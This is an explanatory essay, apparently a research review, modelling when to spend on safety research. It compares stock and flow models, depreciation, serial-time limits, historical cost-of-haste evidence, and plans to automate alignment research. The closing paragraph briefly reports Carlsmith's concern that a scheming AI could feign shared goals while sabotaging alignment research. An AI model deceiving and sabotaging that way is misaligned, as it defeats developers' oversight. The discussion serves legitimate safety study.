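As d grows, the fraction approaches 1, which leaves only m × v, the value of protection at this moment. The table uses a discount rate of 2% and a hazard rate of 0.1%.

| Depreciation rate (d) | Average age of the research in K | Time for K to reach 90% of a new level, starting from zero | Value of a unit of research (flow model = 100%) |
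|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 50 years | 115 years | 49% |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 23 years | 83% |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 2.3 years | 98% |
| 1,200% a year | 1 month | 10 weeks | 99.8% |

The rates in the table can exceed 100% because they apply continuously. A machine that lasts one month on average, for example, wears out at a rate of 1,200% a year. If d were applied once a year instead, its maximum would be 100%, which would leave no safety knowledge for the following year.

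In this version of the equation, a low d makes the stock build slowly as well as decay slowly, so the protection from research arrives later and the planner values research less. In the original equation, research enters the stock at full strength whatever d is, and knowledge that lasts longer is worth more. The last column is therefore not evidence against investing in durable knowledge.

The flow model is a good approximation whenever safety work goes out of date much faster than the danger changes. This is true of a wastewater sample that is useful for a week, but not of a method for detecting unfamiliar viruses that stays useful for 20 years.

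### Late starts, early starts and dangers still to come

A society that has neglected safety can't reach full protection as soon as it starts funding research. In the earlier example, 10 results a year and a d of 10% eventually give a stock of 100, but a society that starts from nothing has about 63 after ten years and 86 after twenty. To reach 86 in a single year, it would need to do about nine times the ordinary amount of research. If a year's research rose only with the square root of its funding, this would cost about 83 times as much as an ordinary year. This figure also assumes that researchers can do all of the work at once.

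Past neglect also changes what the planner should do next. If the hazard rate is proportional to 1/K², a society with half as much knowledge as another faces four times the hazard rate, and its next unit of knowledge removes eight times as much risk. It therefore has good reason to spend more on safety than the other society.

A lapse in research does much less harm in a stock model than in a flow model. If d is 10% and a society stops all research for a year, it keeps about 90% of its knowledge, and its hazard rate rises by around 22%. In year 300 of the flow simulation, the same lapse raises the hazard rate more than a hundredfold.

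The timing of the first spending also changes when knowledge is a stock. In the main version of the 2024 model, the hazard rate peaks on the day spending begins, because current spending sets the current hazard rate and the planner can raise spending quickly from zero. In a stock model, spending sets how fast knowledge grows, and a tiny amount of research adds almost nothing to K.

If technology pushes the hazard rate up by 2% a year and the hazard rate is proportional to 1/K², the stock of safety knowledge K has to grow by 1% a year to stop the rise. If knowledge depreciates at a rate d of 10% a year, this takes research equal to 11% of the stock every year, and 10 of those 11 percentage points only replace what has gone out of date. A planner who builds up research gradually will therefore spend for some time while the hazard rate is still rising, so research has to begin before the date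 at which the hazard rate is meant to peak.

In the simulation in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the planner is already moving people into safety work while the hazard rate is still rising, and the rate begins to fall only later. The past century may look similar, but this is poor evidence for a stock model, because the flow model in the appendix by Trammell and Aschenbrenner produces the same pattern.

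The two models differ most over a danger that people can foresee but that does not exist yet. Suppose a risky technology will arrive in 20 years, and safety spending cannot reduce any other risk. In a flow model, safety spending today is worth nothing because there is no hazard for it to reduce, so the planner should wait until the technology arrives. In a stock model, knowledge gained today is worth whatever part of it will still be useful in 20 years, discounted for the wait. With a discount rate of 2%, that is about 9% (if d is 10%) or 45% (if d is 2%) of what the same knowledge would be worth if gained when the technology arrives.

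These numbers support doing some of the work early, but not all of it as early as possible. Research done in year 19 loses far less to depreciation than research done today, and people will probably be richer by then and miss the money less. But each extra dollar spent in a single year buys less research than the last, so the planner does better by spreading the work over several years. Without these diminishing returns, the planner would leave all of it until just before the danger arrived. The length of the best build-up depends on d and on how sharply returns diminish, and it starts earlier still if some research has to wait for the results of other research.

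### Knowledge that nobody applies

The plain stock model does not account for whether safety knowledge is applied. Engineers may know how to build an electronic lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but no weapon is safer until a technician fits one. Similarly, a vaccine formula does not stop a pandemic if nobody manufactures the vaccine. If a society did excellent safety research and then ignored it, K would be high and the equation would wrongly give a low hazard rate.

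This is a good reason not to use the plain model for every kind of safety work, but not a reason to return to a pure flow model. The mixed model in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft already handles the problem, because its hazard rate depends on safety goods, which take both ideas and current workers to produce. We can add depreciation to it by replacing B with K.

One other change makes it more realistic. In the 2019 draft, the hazard rate becomes infinite if there are no safety workers at all, whatever anyone knows. A simple alternative is

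h = h₀ / (1 + H)²

H = W × K

where h₀ is the hazard rate without any protection. If K is 4 and W is 1, the hazard rate is one twenty-fifth of h₀. If all the workers leave, H is 0 and the hazard rate returns to h₀, although the knowledge is still there. Knowledge has no protective value in a year when nobody applies it, so the value of research depends on whether the planner expects later governments and companies to use the results.

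The mixed model also weakens the conclusion about late starts. A society that has neglected research might have a K of 1 instead of 4. It can still cut its hazard rate to one twenty-fifth of h₀ at once, but it must pay four times as many workers until its research catches up. Whether it can afford this depends on the technology. Four times as many inspectors might make up for poor detection methods, but if there is no working vaccine, no number of nurses will be enough.

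The mixed model, like the flow model, assumes that a society can use safeguards as soon as it pays for them. But trained inspectors and vaccine factories last for years, so the capacity to apply knowledge is also partly a stock, with its own depreciation rate. A society that has the right ideas but no factories can't protect itself this year, though it is better off than one with neither.

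## How the two views rank early and late spending

A society with a fixed safety budget may do best to spend it early or late, depending on how long the effects last. A ten-year example shows how the ranking can reverse. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published model.

Without protection, the hazard rate is 1% a year in years 1 to 5 and 3% a year in years 6 to 10. Cumulative risk is then 5 × 1% + 5 × 3% = 20%. The society has ten units of money and is considering three plans:

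- Early: two units a year for five years, then nothing.
- Even: one unit a year for ten years.
- Late: nothing for five years, then two units a year.

### When protection lasts one year

Under a flow rule, money protects people only in the year the society spends it. Suppose spending s units multiplies that year's hazard rate by e^(−0.5s). One unit then cuts the hazard rate by 39%, and two units by 63%.

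The early plan lowers the hazard rate from 1% to 0.37% in the first five years but leaves it at 3% in the last five, for a cumulative risk of 16.8%. The late plan leaves the rate at 1% in the first five years and lowers it from 3% to 1.1% in the last five, for a cumulative risk of 10.5%. Spreading the spending evenly gives a cumulative risk of 12.1%.

A unit of money removes the same percentage of any year's hazard, so it removes three times as much risk in a dangerous year as in a quiet one. After the society spends two units in a dangerous year, the remaining hazard is 1.1%, still above the 1% of an unprotected quiet year. Moving money to the quiet years would therefore raise cumulative risk, so the late plan is the best way to divide the ten units under this rule.

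### When protection accumulates

Under a stock rule, the same money adds to safety knowledge, K, which depreciates at the rate d:

K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t − 1) + s(t)

The stock K starts at zero and multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−0.1K), so each unit of knowledge removes about a tenth of the remaining hazard. If nothing depreciates, the early plan raises K to 10 by year 5 and keeps it there through all the dangerous years. The late plan reaches 10 only in year 10, near the end of the decade.

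The table gives cumulative risk for each plan.

| Rule | Early | Even | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 16.8% | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| Stock, d = 0 | 8.4% | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Stock, d = 15% | 12.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| Stock, d = 40% | 16.8% | 15.9% | 15.5% |

Figures can be meaningfully compared only within a row, because the 0.5 in the flow rule and the 0.1 in the stock rule are arbitrary, and changing either would shift its whole row up or down. The lower figures in the second row are therefore not evidence that research works better than guards.

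With a d of 15%, a common assumption for business research, cumulative risk over the decade is less than two percentage points lower under the early plan than under the late plan. The early plan's advantage comes from the first five years, when its risk is 3.1%, compared with 5% under the late plan. In the dangerous last five years, the late plan is already slightly better, with a cumulative risk of 9.3% compared with 9.5%.

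When d is 40%, early work fades too quickly. K reaches 4.6 in year 5 and falls below 0.4 by year 10. The early plan still has the advantage in the quiet years, but its cumulative risk in the dangerous years is 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for the late plan.

Early and late change places at a d of about 26%. Between roughly 23% and 30%, even spending is the best of the three.

### What moves the crossing point

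The 26% figure depends on the assumed hazard rates as well as on how safety knowledge ages. If the hazard rate were 2% in all ten years, the total without protection would still be 20%, but the early plan would beat the late plan at any d below 100%. Both plans include the same five years of building up knowledge, which would reduce risk equally because every year is equally dangerous. Only the early plan would also have some protection in the other five years, left over from the earlier spending.

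If instead years 1 to 5 carried no danger, the ranking of early and late spending would reverse at a depreciation rate d between 14% and 15%. Two societies whose knowledge depreciates at 20% a year could therefore rank the two plans differently if one faces a steady danger and the other faces one that has not yet begun.

The example also assumes that the price per unit of research stays the same however much the society does in a year. With no depreciation, its best plan would be to spend all ten units in year 1, for a cumulative risk of 7.4%. In practice, hurried research usually costs more. If a year's research grows only with the square root of that year's spending, two units of money buy 1.41 units of knowledge instead of two.

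Even spending then gives the lowest cumulative risk at all three depreciation rates in the table, because rising costs penalise concentrating spending at the end as much as at the beginning. With a d of 40%, where late spending previously gave the lowest risk, the figures are 17.6% for early, 15.9% for even and 16.6% for late. With no depreciation, they are 10.7%, 10.5% and 15.0%.

### Jones's single risk at the end of a decade

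In Jones's model, all of the danger comes at one moment, after T years of safety spending. The formula for that risk is equivalent to

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and s is the share of income that people spend on safety each year. T × s is therefore total spending, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

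In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which adds up to 1.58 years of GDP over the ten years and cuts the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how Jones's results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
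|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
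| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Safety spending is lower than in the baseline both when it works badly, because it removes little risk, and when it works very well, because people soon run out of risk to remove.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, usually because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year, a third of one percent of GDP, easy to justify. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, which is over $310 billion a year.

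These levels may be unreliable because the calculation appears to mix two units. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. By Jones's figures, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for a decade. Yet the baseline optimum is to spend 15.8% a year, which eliminates only two thirds of that risk.

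Measuring both sides in years of consumption changes the answer substantially. At a 1% risk, the first dollar of safety spending would buy only about 42 cents' worth of protection, so the best amount would be zero. At a 5% risk, which is one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. These corrected figures are a recalculation, not Jones's own. His simulations solve the same equation, so their 8.1% average should be treated with the same caution.

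### Adding depreciation to Jones's model

The formula cannot rank early against late spending because it contains only total spending, T × s. Within the decade, safety spending accumulates like a stock that never depreciates, but the model has no later period in which people could use what they learned.

The best yearly share falls to 10.2% when the danger is 20 years away. Jones reasons that people can spend less each year because they have more years in which to spend. But if safety knowledge depreciates at 15% a year, extending steady spending from ten years to twenty raises the final stock by only about 20%, because most of the extra early work is out of date by the end.

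Depreciation has a smaller effect on the baseline result. With even spending over ten years and a d of 15%, the share of the total effort that survives to the end is

(1 − 0.85^10) / (10 × 0.15) = 54%

Recalculating Jones's result with T × s multiplied by 0.54 and everything else unchanged, including the units, gives a best share of about 14% instead of 15.8%. Each dollar buys less protection, but more of the removable risk is left for the next dollar to reduce. These two effects nearly cancel, so spending falls only slightly, while the remaining risk rises from 0.67% to 0.80%.

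With the corrected units and a 5% risk, the same depreciation cuts the best share from about 8% of GDP to about 2%, so the drop is not always small.

Depreciation changes the timing more. When d is 15%, only 23% of the knowledge bought in year 1 survives until the danger arrives, while a dollar spent in year 10 counts in full. In Jones's baseline with this d, people who can choose a different amount each year spend nothing for the first four years and less than 1% of GDP in year 5, then increase spending to about 34% of GDP in year 10. They would leave even more to the end if giving up a large share of one year's consumption were not so painful.

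Although knowledge accumulates in this version of the model, the best plan is to wait, because nobody is in danger before year 10, research costs no more when people hurry, and knowledge depreciates fairly quickly. Early spending can be the better plan only if the early years are dangerous, hurrying makes research more expensive, or knowledge lasts well into a long dangerous period.

### Models that favour an early start

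*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model with both danger in the early years and durable knowledge. An AI company divides its computing power among making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−S), much as K does in the ten-year example, and S never depreciates in the baseline.

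At full speed, with 5% of computing power going to safety, three quarters of the cumulative risk falls in the second half of the company's progress in capability. The danger also comes late in the ten-year example, where the early plan won when there was no depreciation. Gan likewise concludes that safety work should come early. When the company diverts computing power from customers to safety, the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should start high and fall over time. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, such a plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

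Gan's result reverses the pattern in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft and *Life and Growth*, where research shifts toward safety as society gets richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions. Lost services count equally whenever they occur, so later sacrifices are no easier to bear. The danger ends after the 18 months, so knowledge gained late has little time to be useful. Learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount.

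The last assumption gives early work a large advantage. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so a 10% share is eight times as much computing at the end of the period as at the beginning, but researchers learn no more from it. If the amount mattered too, waiting would look better. Gan also notes that the case for an early start can fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough as the models improve.

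Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, combined slow depreciation with steep costs of haste. They wanted to know how fast donors should spend their money to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, turn out well. Their stock of safety research grows by

K' = x^0.3 − 0.03 × K

where x is this year's research spending. Doubling a year's budget raises that year's research by only 23%, and knowledge depreciates at 3% a year. They track influence over AI developers as a separate stock, which depreciates at 25% a year because a different company may end up building AGI.

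According to one model, donors should usually spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with the 3% at most that they were spending at the time. Even with the same slow depreciation, the best rate depends heavily on when the danger is likely to arrive. When safety is hard to achieve, the best rate is about 35% if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but only 5% to 6.5% if that date is 2050.

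These figures are based on guesses, and Cook says he gave some of them only five minutes' thought. His range for the depreciation of research, 1% to 20%, is wide enough to change the ranking of early and late plans in some versions of the ten-year example. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that donors' money was growing by 20% a year. More than half of the wealth they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt the following month. With slower growth, their model gives a lower spending rate, though still above the actual rate at the time.

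Asteroid defence is a real example of starting early against a steady danger. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) guesses that US planetary defence work has permanently halved the risk from such asteroids, as long as the government keeps paying for surveillance. The ability to deflect an asteroid is a lasting stock, while surveillance is a yearly flow.

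Chevalier uses a generous cost of $3 billion and counts ten years of benefits. On these assumptions, the programme cuts about 1.2 in 100,000 from the chance of a strike that would wipe out the US population, at roughly $0.75 million per expected life saved. Jones's approach would justify $7.5 million per life. If the halving lasts 30 years, the cost falls to about $0.25 million per life, excluding upkeep. Counting only ten years therefore makes actual spending look closer to the benchmark than it is.

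Asteroid defence depends on early detection as well as money. Chevalier thinks a space agency may eventually be almost certain to deflect a dangerous asteroid if astronomers detect it several years before impact.

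## The view that some safety work takes time that money cannot buy

Some researchers think that in much safety research, each step needs the result of the one before it, so a field that gets ten times the money for one year does not make ten years of progress. The calendar time that such research needs is called serial time. Asteroid defense has the same problem. If astronomers discover a dangerous asteroid one month before impact, a bigger budget will barely help, because a spacecraft usually needs months to reach its target and a gentle push needs years to deflect the asteroid enough to miss Earth.

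### Research that has to happen in order

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared deep research to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below it. He called the number of successive stages "serial depth". If research on a danger has many stages, some people may need to start well before the danger is close. Otherwise everyone has to work at the same time at the end, when each extra person adds less.

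Ord was less certain of this argument than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would justify starting shortly before a danger arrives but not decades before. He also could not say whether the time gained would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a bolder claim about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) argued that alignment is shorter of serial time than of researchers. In his invented example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that any number of people can work on at once. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

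Forty researchers could finish all of this in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Hiring more researchers would not make the work finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, the project can start at most one year late. Soares concluded that bringing AGI two years closer would be fatal in this example, even if humanity got all 900 researcher-years of the parallel work in exchange.

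Soares is responding to AI researchers who speed up AI development and defend this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Some of them expect alignment to attract the best scientists and a lot of money once dangerous AI is close. Soares doubts this, and argues that even if it happened, the field would gain researcher-years but not calendar years.

His evidence comes from the history of science. He thinks work like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, needs someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation, who learn the existing framework well enough to see what is wrong with it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will be too short, however many people work on it.

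These cases show that deep work has taken a long time, but they don't show whether more people could have shortened it. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea of general relativity to the final equations, but few other physicists were working on the problem, and nobody knows how long it would have taken with a hundred.

### Three ways to write the limit down

The mildest version of the limit says that extra researchers help less and less:

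R = N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers working at the same time, R is their output per year, and λ is the parallelisation exponent. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating, or if later hires are less suited to the job than earlier ones. To work m times as fast, a field needs m^(1/λ) times as many researchers, but only for 1/m of the time, so the total cost of the work is multiplied by m^(1/λ − 1).

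| Lambda | Researchers needed to double the pace | Researchers needed to do ten years' work in one | Total cost of doing ten years' work in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 22 times | 2.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

Modellers often choose a value near the middle of this table. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of an AI company, uses one half for computing power, so four times as much computing doubles the speed of the company's research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines people and computers into a single measure of research effort and applies lambda to the total, so a laboratory in that model cannot avoid the penalty by buying machines instead of hiring people.

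As long as lambda is above zero, enough money will make up for any lost time, but the cost may be absurd. With a lambda of 0.2, a field of 1,000 researchers would have to grow to 100 million to do ten years' work in one.

A stricter version puts a ceiling on how much research a society can do in a year:

K' = min(R, R_max) − d × K

R_max is the most research that anyone can buy in a year, perhaps because only a few people have the necessary training. In the earlier example of the stock model, a society that each year produced 10 results and lost 10% of its knowledge to depreciation had a stock of 86 after twenty years. If R_max is 15 results a year, a society that starts late needs at least eight and a half years or so to reach 86, whatever its budget. At the same R_max and a depreciation rate d of 10%, the stock K can never exceed 150, so no budget can produce enough knowledge for a danger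 that requires more than that.

A society can raise the ceiling by training more people, but this also takes years. A society that starts late therefore faces a low ceiling partly because it did not train enough people earlier.

The strictest version gives research a minimum duration:

T ≥ max(W / N, L)

In Soares's example, a project needs 1,000 person-years of work, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 25 years. With 20 researchers the project takes at least 50 years, so doubling the staff can save 25 years. Beyond 40 researchers, extra money saves no time because the chain still takes 25 years. More staff can help a late project catch up if it was understaffed, but not if it was already moving as fast as its longest chain allowed.

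The harm from delaying a project of this kind also comes much later. Suppose the finished work would halve the hazard rate, and the society starts ten years late. In a flow model, people go without protection during the first ten years. If the work takes 25 years, they go without it in years 25 to 35 instead. If technology raises the hazard rate by 2% a year, those years are about 65% more dangerous than the first ten.

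Similar limits appear in business research. Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, simulated a company building a resource and attributed the extra cost of building it quickly to productivity, cycle time and limits on what the company can absorb. These three factors roughly match lambda, the longest chain and the ceiling.

### What companies pay to hurry

The term "time compression diseconomies" comes from management research on why companies cannot quickly copy a successful rival. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) tell of an American who asks a British lord how he got such a fine lawn. The lord says it takes good soil, good seed, daily watering and regular mowing, which the visitor thinks he can easily manage, but that the work must be kept up for five centuries.

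Dierickx and Cool claim that spending on research at twice the usual rate for half the time adds less know-how than spending at the usual rate throughout. If lambda is 0.5, the faster spending adds 71% as much. They argue this without new measurements, and they note that many assets do not behave this way. They also say latecomers have a second handicap, because companies with a lot of know-how often find it easier to gain more. A society that had neglected safety would then pay extra to catch up quickly and also get less from each researcher.

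*The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2007) derives the cost of haste mathematically from diminishing returns to effort. Its model fits the lambda version, in which a company can always go faster by spending more.

In *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), the economist Edwin Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues estimated how the cost of 29 product innovations changed with the time taken to develop them. *The Effect of Market-Entry Timing on a Firm's Speed and Cost* (Lee, 2023) reports that Mansfield's average was a 1.75% rise in cost for finishing 1% sooner. A later estimate by Mansfield, for the electrical and instruments industry, was 4.3%.

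In the formula above, finishing 1% sooner raises the total cost by (1/λ − 1)%, so the figures of 1.75% and 4.3% correspond to lambdas of about 0.36 and 0.19. Going from a 1% change to a halving of the time is a big extrapolation, but if the same percentages held, finishing in half the time would cost 3.4 times as much in the first case and 20 times as much in the second.

Speeding up a project seems to cost more when the technology is new. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece 1977) studied 20 projects that used American technology to set up factories abroad, and found that hurrying was more expensive where nobody had commercialised the technology before. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (Mansfield 1988) compared about 200 Japanese and American firms. The Japanese firms had a large advantage in speed and cost when they built on technology from outside the firm, but no clear advantage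 when they built on their own technology. One explanation is that borrowed technology lets a company skip steps that others have already completed. Safety researchers working on an unfamiliar danger have less existing work to build on.

The best evidence against this view comes from the oil and gas industry. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, estimated how speed affected the costs of 459 investment projects between 1997 and 2010. Going faster would have saved money in about 88% of them, with an average saving of $6.3 million for each month gained, and raised costs in the other 12%.

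Most of these projects apparently ran more slowly than their cheapest speed, so finishing sooner would have saved their owners money. A badly organised safety field might also be able to speed up at no extra cost. But a project that would save money by finishing one month sooner may still be impossible to finish in a tenth of the time. These companies were also investing in oil and gas rather than making discoveries. Results vary even within that industry. Lee found that among liquefied natural gas plants built between 1996 and 2007, those built faster cost more. The extra cost was smaller for companies that entered the market late, perhaps because they had learned from the earlier ones.

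British fertility clinics offer a closer parallel to safety knowledge because they accumulate skill. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) reports that the clinics that gained experience fastest improved their success rates less from that experience. The effect was stronger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and weaker at clinics where someone coordinated the different specialists. Fast-growing clinics may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their success rates. Still, the pattern suggests that people need time to learn from one set of cases before they treat the next, and that good management can recover some of the lost learning.

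### Estimates of lambda for whole economies

Growth economists estimate lambda by comparing research spending or the number of researchers with the resulting new knowledge. They call the loss from crowding the "stepping on toes" effect. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average lambda of about 0.2, close to the lower of the two values implied by Mansfield's figures.

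The true figure may be higher. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence that journals publish estimates selectively. Estimates were also larger when economists measured research by labour, as in the formula for lambda, and when they used statistical methods meant to correct for problems such as badly measured research spending.

Long-run growth data cannot settle the matter, as a calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes clear. It uses the equation

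growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where α is a constant, S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. A published estimate for 1930 to 2015 gives a β of 3.1 if lambda is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* switches to a lambda of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Dividing β by lambda gives almost the same number in both cases, 3.1 and 3.2. When technology grows at a steady rate, this ratio is all that the data can reveal. Slow progress despite many more researchers could mean that they crowd each other or that the remaining ideas are harder, and only crowding would make a crash programme inefficient.

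Even a precise estimate of lambda could miss a minimum duration. In Soares's example, lambda is 1 up to 40 researchers and zero after that. An economist who watched the project grow from 20 researchers to 40 would conclude that doubling the staff always halves the time, and could not tell from that data that the next doubling would not shorten the project further.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a small experiment that showed crowding directly. Three groups of AI agents doing research in parallel reached the same performance milestones in fewer hours than one group working alone, but they cost $280 in total, compared with $92, and some of their work was redundant.

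### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known recent example of a crash research programme. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years.

Money bought much of this speed. Vaccine developers normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, but in 2020 they overlapped the stages. Governments and companies also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, at the risk of having to throw the doses away. Large trials saved time too. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 40,000 people, so enough of them caught the virus within a few months to show a clear difference between the vaccine and the placebo.

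Other steps took a fixed amount of time. Volunteers had to wait three weeks between doses, and the US regulator wanted safety data on half of them for at least two months after the second dose. Enrolling twice as many volunteers would not have shortened either period.

The 326 days also don't include most of the research. Scientists had been trying since about 1990 to make medicines from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to alter messenger RNA so that it caused less inflammation. In 2017 researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, described how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines relied on both discoveries.

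Counted from 2005, the vaccines took 15 years to develop. The last year went quickly partly because scientists had already done the slow early steps, mostly without knowing which virus they would be needed for. Developers also had a clear measure of success in whether fewer vaccinated people fell ill. Safety researchers preparing for a catastrophe that has never happened usually have no such measure, so they may find it harder to work quickly even with similar funding.

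### Experiments that can run side by side

Much safety work consists of separate experiments that can run at the same time. A hundred laboratories can test a hundred designs for a protective mask in the same month. One commenter on Soares's post objected that all of his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. Another argued that rough, practical alignment methods might be good enough for AI systems only slightly more capable than today's. Researchers could then use those systems to improve the methods before building the next ones, and might never need the complete theory that takes decades.

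Soares accepts part of this. He thinks that the closer a project is to observing how existing AI systems behave, the more people can work on it at once. Another participant in the discussion replied to the point about wartime that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem. Thousands of engineers can help once researchers have a framework for deciding what to build and how to test it, but until then even many experiments may address the wrong question.

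Running experiments without waiting to learn from earlier ones can greatly increase the number needed. Suppose a problem has three stages, each with ten possible approaches, and only one approach at each stage works. A team that waits for the results of each stage needs at most three rounds of ten experiments, or 30 in total, while a team that cannot wait has to try all 1,000 combinations at once. With six stages, the first team needs 60 experiments and the second needs one million.

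Money can therefore replace serial time, but the cost multiplies with every stage. Researchers must also list every possible approach at the start, which they can do for mask materials or vaccine doses but not for concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Soares's case is much stronger where safety depends on such concepts than where researchers already know what to test.

Parallel work can also shorten the chain. The commenter who brought up wartime engineering pointed out that researchers may need results from many separate experiments to learn which long projects are worth starting. If so, doing the theory first and the experiments later would waste time too.

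Even if Soares is right about the chain, most of the spending can be delayed. In his example, four people could work alone on the long pieces for the first 20 years, and another 180 could join them for the last five. The project would still finish in 25 years, with only 8% of its person-years spent in the first 20. This plan depends on knowing from the start which four pieces take 25 years. Researchers who were unsure would have to start more projects early, including some that turned out to be short or useless.

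## The view that AI researchers will do most of the work later

Hurried research is expensive partly because trained people are scarce and get in each other's way. AI systems that could do safety research would ease both problems, since a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model once it has the chips. A model that works ten times faster than a person also shortens a chain of dependent steps, which extra staff cannot do, so the 25-year chain in Soares's example might take two and a half years. One calendar year could then produce ten or more years of progress at today's pace, and a funder who pays people to do the same work now is buying it too early.

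Current prices support this view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, estimate that an automated alignment researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for its experiments. They paid human researchers $150 an hour. If an hour of AI work were worth as much as an hour of human work, a dollar saved until AI could do the research would buy about 37 times as much research. Knowledge bought later also has less time to depreciate before the danger arrives.

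The best argument for saving most of a safety budget is that AI systems will do most of the safety research later. It depends on AI systems becoming good at this research before they become dangerous, and on the time between the two being long enough to use the money.

### OpenAI's plan and Carlsmith's analysis

OpenAI based a plan on this view in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align more capable systems.

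The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised 20%. This says little about whether the plan could have worked technically, but it is a warning to anyone who counts on a company to spend heavily on safety later. OpenAI has kept the goal in another form. It aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

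In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets as a milestone an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes empirical research, where an experiment can show whether a method worked, from conceptual research, where people have to judge an argument. Empirical work is easier to check, so he would automate it first and use the results to make progress on the conceptual work.

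Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of doing this safely, but he describes several ways it could fail. People may be unable to tell good research from bad. A scheming AI, one that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, may sabotage the research. Or the developers may give the work too little time and computing power.

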